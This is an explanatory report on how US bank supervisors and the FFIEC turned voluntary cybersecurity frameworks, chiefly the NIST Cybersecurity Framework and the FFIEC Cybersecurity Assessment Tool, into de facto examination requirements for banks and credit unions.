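# How bank supervisors turn voluntary technology frameworks into de facto requirements

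## Who supervises banks and which documents bind them

Bank supervisors are government agencies that check whether each bank is sound and obeys the law. Supervision follows regulation, which is the writing of general rules, and in the United States most of it happens in private. Agency employees called examiners review a bank's records and controls and report their findings to its board of directors. Much of their work now concerns computer systems.

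Examiners need a detailed description of good practice to review a bank's technology, and the law supplies only a rough one. Other bodies have published more detailed descriptions as voluntary frameworks, which are sets of practices that an organisation may adopt or ignore. The best-known framework in cybersecurity comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency with no power over banks. Once examiners start to measure banks against such a framework, it can become a de facto requirement, which is something that no law or regulation obliges a bank to do but that the bank cannot in practice decline without consequences.

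### The agencies

A bank's supervisors depend on its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. It also supervises federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC runs the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails, so it has money at stake in every bank it insures. Credit unions have their own federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA).

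Most of the institutions concerned are small. In a joint rule with the FDIC, the OCC (2026) counted 986 institutions under its supervision, about 602 of them below the federal small-business threshold, which for a bank is $850 million in assets. The FDIC counted 2,700, about 1,978 of them below the threshold. A bank of that size may have only a handful of technology staff, so adopting a ready-made framework is much less work than designing an alternative and defending it to an examiner.

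The federal agencies and the state supervisors agree on common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The council does not supervise banks itself. It recommends rating systems and publishes a handbook for technology examiners, and each member agency applies these to the banks it supervises. When every member adopts an FFIEC document, a bank cannot avoid it by changing its charter.

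### One technology examination

According to the FDIC in the joint rule, qualifying small banks get an examination every 18 months and other banks every 12. The schedule is somewhat flexible. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it was tailoring the scope and frequency of their examinations to their risk, according to Reg Report's *OCC addresses exam procedures for community banks* (2025). At the largest banks, examiners work year-round and carry out a series of narrower reviews.

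A hypothetical state-chartered bank has $600 million in assets and is outside the Federal Reserve System. Some weeks before its examination, the examiners send it a letter listing the documents they want to see. The list will probably include the bank's written information security programme, its latest risk assessment, its last report on security to the board, the results of recent tests and audits, and its reviews of the companies that run its main systems. These items correspond to legal duties. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, which have near-identical counterparts at the other agencies, require a bank to have a written programme, assess threats, test key controls, oversee its service providers and report to the board at least once a year. If the letter also asks for a completed self-assessment under an outside framework, that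 request appears in the same list as the legally required documents, and a busy security officer has little reason to distinguish between them.

Examiners read the documents the bank sends, decide which areas need closer review, and interview the people who run the systems. They also check samples of records against the bank's policies. For example, if the policy is to cut off departing employees' access on their last day, an examiner may take a list of recent leavers and check when each person's access ended. Written procedures, such as those in the FFIEC's *Information Technology Examination Handbook*, largely determine which questions examiners ask.

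Near the end of an examination, examiners go over their conclusions with management. They include the more serious ones in the report as matters requiring attention, written findings in which they direct the board to correct a weakness. The report of examination then goes to the board with the bank's ratings, and both are confidential by law.

### The two ratings

Technology has its own rating scale, the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT). The Federal Reserve's *Information Technology* describes it as an internal system that federal and state regulators use to identify banks and service providers that need special attention. The State of Michigan's *URSIT Ratings* lists four components: audit, management, development and acquisition, and support and delivery. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The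 Kansas OSBC's *Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT)* says a composite of 1 means "strong performance in every respect", with only minor weaknesses.

Examiners use judgement to set the composite rating. According to an archived FFIEC handbook, the composite is not an arithmetic average, and one poor component may weigh heavily on it. A bank with three components rated 1 and a 4 for support and delivery averages 1.75, yet its examiners could reasonably give it a 3. An examiner's general impression of how well a bank manages its technology can therefore affect the rating, and a completed framework assessment can help form that impression.

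Bankers worry most about the CAMELS rating, which covers the whole bank. It is named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It too runs from 1 to 5, and the FFIEC first adopted it in 1979, according to Duane Morris' *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) says the rating can affect whether a bank may merge, open branches or expand, and how exposed it is to enforcement.

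CAMELS has no separate technology component, so a weak technology examination affects the rating mainly through the management component. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS since 1996, which could weaken this effect. Under the proposal, findings from specialist reviews would influence the management rating only if they affect the bank's financial condition, represent material financial risks or reflect significant breaches of law, as Forvis Mazars' *FFIEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of CAMELS Framework* (2026) explains. The proposal would also reduce the weight of the management rating in the composite, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) reports that some public comments instead suggested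 giving technology a prominent component of its own. The proposal was still pending in September 2026.

### Six kinds of document

A bank's compliance staff handle many official documents, which often share the same tone but vary greatly in legal force.

| Document | Example | What can follow if a bank departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Orders and money penalties |
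| Regulation | A rule an agency adopts after public notice and comment | The same, as a violation of law |
| Enforceable guidelines | The interagency information security guidelines | The agency may demand a plan, and must issue an order if the plan fails |
| Supervisory guidance | An OCC bulletin on managing a type of risk | No legal breach, though examiners may cite it as an example of sound practice |
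| Examiner handbook | The FFIEC's technology handbook | Nothing directly; it instructs examiners |
| Outside framework | The NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Nothing directly |

Guidelines and guidance are easily confused. Guidelines, in the sense of the third row, rest on a statute that provides a way to enforce them, while guidance is an agency's statement of its views. The OCC's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, which is itself part of the agency's regulations, says that guidance "does not have the force and effect of law" and that examiners will not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it. But the statement also describes guidance as an outline of the OCC's "supervisory expectations" and lets examiners refer to guidance in writing for examples of safe and sound conduct. The NCUA's statement of the same name contains the same commitment and the same exception.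 Banks and their supervisors have long disputed how much this commitment matters in an actual examination.

Handbooks rank below guidance because they are written for the agency's own staff. But a handbook may matter more to a bank in practice, because it shapes what examiners ask.

### Where a framework can attach to the law

An outside framework has no legal force of its own, so any force it has must come from existing law. For technology, the first source is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Section 501(b), under the U.S. Code's heading *Protection of nonpublic personal information* (1999), requires the agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for the administrative, technical and physical safeguards that protect customer records. Congress left the details to the agencies but set three aims: to keep the records secure and confidential, to protect against anticipated threats, and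 to prevent unauthorised access that could cause customers substantial harm or inconvenience.

The agencies answered with the interagency information security guidelines, in force since July 2001. The OCC's version is Appendix B to part 30 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (12 CFR 30), the Federal Reserve's is in part 208, the FDIC's in part 364 and the NCUA's in part 748. The agencies passed much of the same discretion on to the banks. A bank must identify "reasonably foreseeable" threats and have safeguards "appropriate to the size and complexity of the bank". It must consider eight kinds of measure, including access controls, encryption, background checks and a plan for responding to break-ins, and adopt those it "concludes are appropriate". It must also test its key controls as often as its own risk assessment suggests and use "appropriate due diligence" in choosing service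 providers.

There are good reasons to write rules this way, since a list of approved technologies from 2001 would have been useless within a few years and a bank with two branches does not need the defences of one with two thousand. But the guidelines call for the bank to assess whether its controls are sufficient without providing a scale for that assessment. Somebody therefore has to decide what "appropriate" means at the examination.

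The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (NIST CSF) is a catalogue of outcomes for managing cyber risk, grouped under broad functions. NIST first issued it in February 2014, after a 2013 executive order called for a voluntary framework to protect critical infrastructure such as power, transport and finance. The original five functions were identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, and version 2.0, issued in February 2024, added govern. Version 2.0 divides the functions into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory states a result, for instance that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users. The organisation decides how to achieve it, though NIST points to more technical standards that can help. An organisation can write a "current profile" of the outcomes it achieves now and a "target profile" of those it wants, then plan work to close the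 gap. Four tiers, from partial to adaptive, describe how rigorously it manages cyber risk. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework or set a passing mark.

When an examiner asks how a bank decided that its safeguards were appropriate, a bank with a NIST CSF profile can hand over the profile, while a bank without one must explain its own method, which the examiner must then work to understand. The guidelines contain no preference for the first bank's approach. The agencies have nonetheless encouraged banks to look outside the binding text for help. The Federal Reserve's small-entity guide to the guidelines, for example, has an appendix of resources for assessing risks and designing a security programme. The FFIEC described the contents of its own cyber self-assessment, the 2015 Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, as consistent with the NIST CSF.

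The guidelines are enforceable because of section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Standards for safety and soundness*. When Congress passed it in 1991, it required the agencies to set their standards by regulation. In 1994 it let them use a "regulation or guideline". If a bank fails to meet a standard, the agency "shall" require a plan to correct the failure if the standard is in a regulation, and "may" require one if it is in a guideline. Once the agency requires a plan, the process is the same in either case. The bank generally has 30 days to submit the plan. If it submits no acceptable plan, or fails in some material way to carry one out, the agency must order it to correct the deficiency, and may stop it from growing or make it hold more capital until it does. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley guidelines use the same process, and *Purpose* (1995), the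 opening section of the OCC's procedures in part 30, lists them among the standards that part covers.

A bank can face an enforcement order for neglecting safety and soundness guidelines even though the OCC does not consider that a violation of law. The OCC and the FDIC wrote in their 2026 rule that failing to conform to guidelines is not a violation of law. But the OCC's enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters*, lists noncompliance with safety and soundness guidelines as a separate ground for enforcement, alongside violations and unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve's rule on guidance, *Use of supervisory guidance* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, also expressly preserves the ability of section 39 guidelines "to create binding legal obligations".

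Section 8 of the same Act gives the agencies a second possible legal basis for enforcing a framework. They can respond to an "unsafe or unsound practice" with cease-and-desist orders or money penalties, and the FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance. Congress did not define the phrase. During the passage of a 1966 law, John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, described it as conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could result in abnormal risk or loss, and some courts relied on his description. If most banks of a certain size follow a framework, an examiner can argue that it has become a generally accepted standard.

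That argument is now weaker. Since 2 November 2026, a practice at a bank under the OCC or the FDIC counts as unsafe or unsound only if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. A framework can be evidence only on the first condition. The agencies also agreed with commenters that prudent operation does not require a bank to adopt what examiners regard as best practice, including practices they have seen at its peers. But the agencies refused to publish a list of generally accepted standards or to create a safe harbour, and left the matter to examiners' judgement.

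Security failures can still qualify as unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies give the example of a bank that runs unsupported operating systems and is slow to install software patches, weaknesses that other controls may not readily offset and that attackers commonly exploit with ransomware. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The new definition applies only going forward, so the developments in cybersecurity frameworks between 2014 and 2025 took place under the older, looser wording.

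### Five questions

If a regulation names a framework and requires banks to use it, the requirement is formal rather than de facto. Cases are harder to classify when the text describes the framework as voluntary but banks treat it as mandatory. Five questions help to classify these cases.

1. Is there a binding rule behind the framework? Yes: a cybersecurity framework helps a bank to show that its safeguards are "appropriate", as the guidelines demand. No: a voluntary standard for saving energy in data centres has no banking rule behind it.
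2. Do examiners use it? Yes: the request letter asks for the bank's completed assessment under the framework. No: neither the letter nor the examination procedures mention it.
3. Does departing from it cost anything? Yes: a bank that skipped the framework gets a worse technology rating, or spends months defending its own method. No: an examiner suggests the framework, the bank declines, and nothing follows.
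4. Do examiners accept alternatives? Yes: the bank presents an assessment under a different standard and the examiner works from that. No: the examiner asks the bank to do it again in the preferred format.
5. Can the bank contest a finding? Yes: an appeal goes to people who had no part in the finding and who look at the facts afresh. No: the appeal goes back to the office that made it.

A yes to any of the first three questions is a sign that the framework has become a requirement, while a yes to either of the last two is a sign that it has not, or that the bank has a way out. The answers do not add up to a score. The third question matters most because the definition depends on cost. If the answer to it is no, the framework is voluntary in practice, however often examiners mention it.

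The third question is also among the hardest to answer from outside. Statutes, guidelines and examiners' handbooks are public, so a patient outsider can answer the first question and much of the second. Reports of examination and ratings are confidential, so evidence about cost and alternatives must come from less direct sources, such as bankers' complaints, agencies' own reviews and the occasional public order. The rules on appeals are public, but they don't show whether a bank would dare to use them. Those rules may also change. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-2* (2026) announced a proposal for an appeals board that would review disputed findings from scratch.

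The 2026 rule requires the OCC and the FDIC to expect more of a large, complex bank than of a small one. The same framework may therefore be nearly compulsory for the large bank and optional for the small one.

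## How the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool scored a bank

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework has no passing mark, so an examiner cannot tell from it alone whether a bank has done enough. In June 2015 the FFIEC published the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT), which was closer to a marking scheme. It consisted of 39 risk ratings and 494 yes-or-no statements for a bank to answer. Its use was voluntary throughout, and the FFIEC withdrew it on 31 August 2025.

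### From an executive order to a questionnaire

Congress worked on several bills to protect critical infrastructure in 2011 and 2012 but enacted none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014). President Barack Obama responded by signing Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), gave NIST 240 days to publish a draft framework and a year to finish it. NIST's task, according to The White House's *Cybersecurity*, was to find existing voluntary standards and good industry practice and build them into the framework. Obama also wanted guidance on measuring how well an organisation was carrying it out. NIST offered four tiers but wrote in the 2014 framework that they did not represent maturity levels, which left others to develop a way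 of measuring progress.

Adopting the framework was voluntary, and Obama asked his departments to suggest incentives for it. But he also told the regulators of critical infrastructure to report whether they had clear authority to base requirements on the framework. He only "encouraged" independent regulatory agencies, which by law include the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, to consider acting on their own. The order gave no agency new power over the security of critical infrastructure, so bank supervisors had to rely on existing law.

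In the summer of 2014, a few months after NIST published the framework, the FFIEC's members piloted a "cybersecurity examination work program," a list of procedures for examiners, at more than 500 community institutions (FFIEC, 2014). They ran the pilot as a supplement to regular examinations and based it on expectations already in the FFIEC's handbooks (FFIEC, 2014). The council offered the CAT to banks as a self-assessment, but the tool grew out of this examination pilot.

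The FFIEC published general observations from the pilot about what "many" or "most" institutions did, but no statistics. Inherent risk varied widely among the institutions. Most kept event logs, but used them to understand incidents after they happened. Many boards discussed cybersecurity when an attack was in the news or had hit their own institution. Many institutions learned about threats from media reports and service providers, and shared information when law enforcement or a regulator prompted them.

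Several of these habits reappeared a year later at baseline, the lowest level of the CAT. A baseline bank uses its event logs "for investigations once an event has occurred" and discusses security risks in management meetings "when prompted by highly visible cyber events or regulatory alerts". The FFIEC traced these statements to its handbook, but the likeness suggests that it also set the bottom of the scale close to what small banks were already doing. It added at least one practice that it had previously only recommended. When it released its observations in November 2014, the FFIEC recommended that institutions join the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), an industry group that circulates warnings about threats. Less than eight months later, the baseline statements included belonging to FS-ISAC or a similar source.

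### Rating the risk

A bank's managers began with inherent risk, the risk from a bank's activities before it applies any controls. They rated 39 activities, services and characteristics in five categories: technologies and connections (14), delivery channels (3), online and mobile products and technology services (14), organisational characteristics (7) and external threats (1). Each item had five ratings, from "least" to "most", usually with numerical thresholds. For instance, a bank with 1 to 20 internet connections rated that item "minimal", and a bank with more than 200 rated it "most".

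If an item fell between two levels, the managers were to choose the higher one. They then counted the items at each level. In the User's Guide, the FFIEC suggested that a bank with most of its items at one level might take that level as its overall profile, though managers could give extra weight to a category that worried them.

Counting is quick but can mislead. A bank that used more than ten cloud providers for critical work belonged at the "most" risk level for cloud computing, however carefully it had chosen them. In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2019), the agencies reported an industry group's complaint that this approach was "very linear", because cloud companies differ in their risks and controls. The group wanted banks to get credit for managing vendors well. The agencies replied that they had recently added response options to the tool, but those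 options were in the half where banks described their controls, and the risk ratings did not change.

### Rating the controls

The second half measured what the FFIEC called cybersecurity maturity. It had five domains, with nearly the same headings as the pilot's, and managers decided which statements in each domain were true of their bank.

| Domain | Baseline statements | All statements |
|---|---|---|
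| 1. Cyber risk management and oversight | 31 | 141 |
| 2. Threat intelligence and collaboration | 8 | 45 |
| 3. Cybersecurity controls | 51 | 174 |
| 4. External dependency management | 16 | 51 |
| 5. Cyber incident management and resilience | 17 | 83 |
| Total | 123 | 494 |

ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, also gives totals of 39 risk items and 494 statements in *The US FFIEC's Cybersecurity Assessment Tool in Numbers*.

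Above the 123 baseline statements, the tool had 113 at the "evolving" level, 113 at "intermediate", 86 at "advanced" and 59 at "innovative". Many subjects recur at several levels in a more demanding form. The FFIEC (2016) illustrated this with budgets in its answers to common questions. At baseline, a bank's budget process includes spending on information security. At evolving, staff also use that process to request cybersecurity tools and personnel, and the bank estimates what an incident might cost. At intermediate, individual business units budget for cybersecurity, and at advanced, the requests follow from an overall cybersecurity strategy. A bank at the innovative level generally develops new controls or tools that the rest of the industry might use.

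A bank reached a level in a domain only if it met every statement at that level and all lower levels. Some statements were marked as not applying to banks without, for example, wireless networks or software development, and those banks could skip them without penalty. Each domain had its own result, and the FFIEC did not intend banks to combine the five into an overall score.

A rule like this is harder to satisfy in a domain with more statements. If a bank has a 98% chance of meeting any given baseline statement, and the chances are independent, it will reach baseline in domain 2, which has eight statements, about 85% of the time. It will do so in domain 3, which has 51, about 36% of the time, and in all five domains together about 8% of the time. Real banks would do better, because a bank that meets most of the statements will tend to meet the rest too, but a competent bank could still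 easily fall short somewhere.

Until 2017 the form accepted only yes or no, as NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, pointed out. This was awkward for a bank that lacked the control described in a statement but had another that did the same job. In 2016 the FFIEC had told such banks they could customise the tool to account for these compensating controls, which left each bank to make its own rule. The council announced a revised version on 31 May 2017, according to JD Supra's *FFIEC Updates Cybersecurity Assessment*. It added a third answer, "yes with compensating controls", which counted in full towards a level. The substitute control had to give "equivalent or comparable protection". The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council Releases Updated Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* lists only one other key change, an updated mapping to the FFIEC's handbook.

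Managers finished by comparing the bank's risk level with its maturity levels. The User's Guide has a grid for this, and its general principle is that maturity should rise with risk. There was no formula and no single expected maturity level. If managers found a mismatch, they could reduce the risk, for example by dropping a service, or set a higher maturity target and plan how to reach it.

### A worked example

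The hypothetical state-chartered bank with $600 million in assets fills in the risk profile first.

| Risk level | Items at this level | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | It offers no trust services |
| Minimal | 20 | It has 90 employees |
| Moderate | 7 | Retail customers can pay bills and deposit cheques on its mobile app |
| Significant | 1 | It announced an acquisition six months ago |
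| Most | 0 | |

Twenty of the 39 items are at "minimal". That is a bare majority, and the managers adopt it as the bank's overall profile.

They turn next to domain 2, on threat intelligence. The bank does well here because an outside firm monitors its systems around the clock, and the FFIEC let banks count what a service provider does on their behalf. It falls short on one baseline statement, that it reviews its security logs and retains them securely, because an old loan-servicing system overwrites its logs every week and nobody can change the setting.

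In place of the missing logs, a separate device records all activity on the loan system, and the outside firm reviews the recordings and stores them for a year. The managers judge that this protects the bank about as well as the logs would.

| Level in domain 2 | Statements | Met, ignoring the substitute | Met, counting the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Evolving | 7 | 7 | 7 |
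| Intermediate | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Advanced | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovative | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 17 | 18 |
| Result | | Below baseline | Evolving |

One answer moves the bank from below the bottom of the scale to the second level. If the FFIEC had scored domains by the percentage of statements met, that answer would have moved the bank from 38% to 40%. The rule can also rank a bank above one that meets more statements. A bank that meets only the eight baseline statements reaches baseline, while this bank, without the substitute, meets 17 statements and does not.

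With the substitute, the managers can report a low-risk bank with controls one step above the minimum. Otherwise, they have to explain to their board why a bank with round-the-clock monitoring is below baseline and what they will do about a system they may not be able to replace for years.

The agencies first estimated that completing the assessment would take any institution 80 hours a year. After complaints, they raised the figure to 120 hours for a bank of this size and 180 for the largest, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2015). The new figures still left out time spent reporting to management, making improvements and preparing for an examination. One commenter thought small institutions would need hundreds of hours and large ones 1,000 to 2,000 or more.

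### Why the FFIEC built it this way

Many CAT statements describe methods, rather than outcomes as NIST does. For example, a bank limits password attempts, changes default passwords before a system goes live, and checks its firewall rules at least quarterly. A security officer at a small bank can answer such statements without much interpretation and compare the answers with last year's, which gave the FFIEC the "repeatable" and measurable process it wanted.

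Statements about methods go out of date. The 2017 revision kept password complexity among its baseline statements, and a month later NIST advised organisations to stop forcing users to mix different types of character. Other statements were too vague to go out of date, but commenters in 2015 called many of them subjective. Two managers at the same bank could honestly disagree about whether its policies were "commensurate with its risk and complexity", yet the form required a yes or a no.

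There is a good argument for using maturity levels instead of a single pass mark. Any one mark would have been too low for the largest banks or too high for the smallest, and a bank that passed would not have learned what to improve next. Levels probably also appealed to the agencies for legal reasons, since a compulsory pass mark would have looked very much like a regulation issued without notice and comment. When one commenter suggested that the form assign a maturity level automatically once a bank had completed its risk profile, the agencies declined, writing in the same Federal Register notice that they had no "expectations for any financial institution to reach a specific maturity level".

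Four commenters objected to the "all or nothing" rule for reaching a maturity level, because a bank might get no credit for an advanced control that made up for a missing basic one. Others found the whole maturity model too prescriptive. The agencies mainly answered that nobody had to use the tool. The 2017 revision answered the objection to the rule better, but only partly, by letting a bank count a substitute for a missing control. A single gap with no substitute still kept the whole domain at a lower level.

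Commenters also questioned whether banks needed their own tool. Two noted that several frameworks already existed, and one warned that a separate tool could weaken the NIST CSF as a common language between industries. A bank, its telephone company and its power supplier can discuss an attack more easily if they all organise their defences in the same way. In 2019 the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, added that NIST's framework had an international community of users and asked the agencies to align the CAT with it more closely.

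The agencies replied that smaller institutions had asked them for a way to assess cyber risk in banking terms. The CAT has items for wire transfers, cash machines and merchant deposits, which would not make sense in a framework that also has to suit a water company. The 2013 executive order had anticipated supplements for particular sectors. To limit duplication, the FFIEC included an appendix that matched the CAT to overlapping parts of the NIST CSF, and NIST reviewed it. Banks could not use the appendix to convert a NIST profile into a CAT score, because NIST's outcomes do not have maturity levels. The FFIEC eventually changed its position and referred banks directly to the NIST CSF in its *CAT Sunset Statement*.

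### What the baseline restated

After each baseline statement, the FFIEC printed a reference to its technology handbook or the accompanying examiners' procedures. The 371 statements above baseline have no such references. In an appendix, the FFIEC (2017) quoted the passages behind each baseline statement. Some passages repeat legal duties under the interagency information security guidelines, and others go beyond those duties.

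| Baseline statement, in short | Is it in the interagency guidelines? | What the handbook contains |
|---|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable threats to customer information | Yes | Much the same duty |
| Report to the board every year on information security and business continuity | Only the information security part | Both parts |
| Keep an inventory of hardware, software and data | Not by name | The inventory, and a procedure for examiners to check it |
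| Have policies on sharing information about threats | No | Advice to consider sharing attack data and to take part in a sharing forum |

The User's Guide defines baseline as the minimum expectations "required by law and regulations or recommended in supervisory guidance". A legal duty and a recommendation therefore had the same effect on the score, and a bank could not tell from the level which was which. For example, the handbook's information security booklet only advises management to "consider whether" to share attack data, although its management booklet is firmer. The CAT turned this into a policy on threat information that a bank either had or did not have. A bank without one fell below baseline for all of domain 1, even if it met the other 30 baseline statements there.

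The handbook references also limited what a bank could gain by refusing to use the tool. Examiners would still ask about most of the baseline content, because it came from their own procedures. For example, they would check the bank's inventory of hardware and software whether or not it had filled in the form. A bank that did fill in the form also gave examiners a written list of its shortcomings.

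For national banks, the baseline maturity level was close to a pass mark, although the agencies said they had not set one. The OCC's *Cybersecurity* (2016), a bulletin answering bankers' questions, repeated that the agency expected no particular maturity level and would not cite a bank solely for missing a statement or a level. It also said that most banks "should be capable of achieving the baseline maturity in each domain". Because the baseline followed existing law and guidance, failure to reach it "could indicate" a violation of law or a weakness that warranted a matter requiring attention.

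The FFIEC described the evolving level, the next above baseline, in terms of procedures and policies "that are not already required". A bank could therefore cite the tool if an examiner treated one of those statements as an obligation. But the FFIEC also said that maturity should rise with risk, so a bank with a significant risk profile could meet everything at baseline and still appear, on the FFIEC's own grid, to have done too little.

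In October 2016 the FFIEC wrote that it was revising the handbook's booklets to include, among other things, "concepts in the Assessment", and that it would then update the appendix to match. An idea that first appeared in the voluntary tool could therefore enter the examiners' handbook, which the FFIEC could then cite as the source of a baseline statement.

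## How a voluntary assessment entered bank examinations

The FFIEC's members developed the CAT from an examination pilot and began using it in examinations within months of its release on 30 June 2015. Three federal agencies wrote to their banks about the tool in the week of its release. All three described it as an aid to management, but they differed on what examiners would do with it.

### The letters of 2015

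In Bulletin 2015-31, the OCC wrote that use of the tool was "optional for financial institutions" and that its examiners "will use the Assessment to supplement exam work", starting in late 2015. It addressed the bulletin to both chief executives and "All Examining Personnel".

Two days later the Federal Reserve issued its own letter, *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool for Chief Executive Officers and Boards of Directors* (2015), which it numbered SR 15-9. Maryann Hunter, the acting head of bank supervision, wrote that the Federal Reserve planned to use the tool "as part of our examination process" from late 2015 or early 2016. The letter does not contain the words "voluntary" or "optional." Hunter promised to "tailor expectations" for institutions with low cyber risk, which suggests that supervisors had expectations about the tool even though banks did not have to complete it.

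The FDIC committed its examiners to less than the other agencies did. Its *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2015), released the same day as letter FIL-28-2015, states, "Use of the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool is voluntary." Examiners would discuss the tool with management to make sure banks knew about it, and would answer questions.

Banks could still decline to complete the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT), so the OCC did not strictly contradict itself, but that choice mattered much less once examiners completed it anyway. In October 2016 the OCC told bankers that its examiners would finish a first round of assessments at every bank by the end of supervisory year 2017 and update the data at later examinations. Their request letters would cover the information they needed. If a bank had done its own assessment and the examiner's results differed, the two sides would discuss why. If a national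 bank declined to use the tool, an examiner would still produce a CAT result from the bank's own documents, and most security officers would rather know the result before the examiner did.

The Federal Reserve eventually stated the distinction more clearly in *Less Risky Business*, an article in Community Banking Connections, its publication for small banks: "The supervisory expectation is that an institution will assess its cybersecurity risk". The article described the CAT as "one option" for doing so. On this account, a bank that declined to use the CAT still had to assess its risk and needed some other form to show that it had.

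### States that required an assessment

Suppose the hypothetical $600 million bank is in Texas. In July 2015 its federal supervisor, the FDIC, told it that the CAT was voluntary. In September its state supervisor, the Texas Department of Banking, issued *Cybersecurity Assessments & the FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2015), in which commissioner Charles Cooper required every state bank to measure its "inherent cyber risks and cybersecurity maturity" by 31 December. The two halves of the CAT have those names.

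Cooper agreed that the tool was voluntary but argued that "measuring risk and preparedness have never been optional elements of banking". He encouraged banks to use the CAT because it was the only method designed for their industry. He invited any bank that preferred another method, such as the NIST CSF, to discuss it with his staff, a step that banks using the CAT did not have to take. Examiners would begin reviewing completed assessments on 1 January 2016. Cooper thought the usual 18-month cycle was too long to wait, so examiners would also contact some banks between visits.

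He also went further than the federal agencies on maturity levels. He wrote that there was a "regulatory expectation" that all banks would reach at least the baseline level, because the FFIEC had drawn the baseline statements from existing guidance. The OCC's position a year later was that it did not expect any bank to reach a particular maturity level. A state-chartered bank and a national bank in Texas could therefore read opposite official statements about the same assessment. By April 2016, the Texas Department of Banking (2016) was telling legislators that it had begun evaluating state banks against the baseline.

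Massachusetts followed two weeks after Texas. The Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Cybersecurity Assessments & the FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2015) repeats much of Cooper's notice word for word, with a final deadline of 31 March 2016. On 30 November, the Division sent a second letter with the same title to the firms it licensed that do not take deposits. This time it was only "strongly encouraging" them to do an assessment by the end of June 2016, and its examiners would start reviewing the results on 1 July. In March 2016, the Division added a cybersecurity module to all its examinations of banks and other licensees, according to the law firm Orrick's *Massachusetts Division of Banks Issues New Cybersecurity Exam Procedures* (2016).

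Neither state cited a statute or regulation for its requirement. The interagency guidelines offered some support because they already required banks to assess threats and the adequacy of their controls, but measuring "maturity" was new. The trade press said little about the difference between requiring an assessment and requiring the CAT. Bank Director's *2016 Risk Practices Survey* (2016), read mainly by bank directors and executives, reported that several states had "mandated" use of the CAT.

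Texas kept its requirement when the FFIEC announced that it would withdraw the CAT. The Texas Department of Banking reminded its banks the same day that they must still assess their cybersecurity every year (*Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council Announces the Sunset of Cybersecurity Assessment Tool*, 2024). The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state agencies, likewise told banks across the country that expectations for self-assessments "have not changed" (*FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024).

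### The credit union version

In an early comment that CUInsight published, the credit union trade group NAFCU welcomed a voluntary tool but worried about the agencies' plan to ask for copies of completed assessments.

The NCUA then built a version for examiners, the Automated Cybersecurity Examination Tool (ACET), which closely followed the CAT's risk profile and maturity statements. Examiners began using it in 2018 at credit unions with more than $1 billion in assets, and in 2019 the NCUA extended it to those above $250 million. The agency did not release a version that credit unions could download and run themselves until 2021. It renamed the tool the Automated Cybersecurity Evaluation Toolbox, keeping the initials, and described its use as voluntary. Credit unions therefore first encountered the tool in examinations, whereas banks had received the CAT as a self-assessment before examiners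 adopted it. By 2023 NCUA examiners had moved to a separate programme, the Information Security Examination, and ACET remained as a self-assessment.

### The dispute over choice and hours

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects information from the public, even if answering is voluntary. The bank agencies had to renew this approval for the CAT every few years and invite comments each time. These comments are most of the public evidence on how bankers saw the tool, but there are few of them. The agencies received eighteen in the first round of 2015, six in the second, three in 2019 and one in 2022. Trade associations wrote many of them on behalf of their members.

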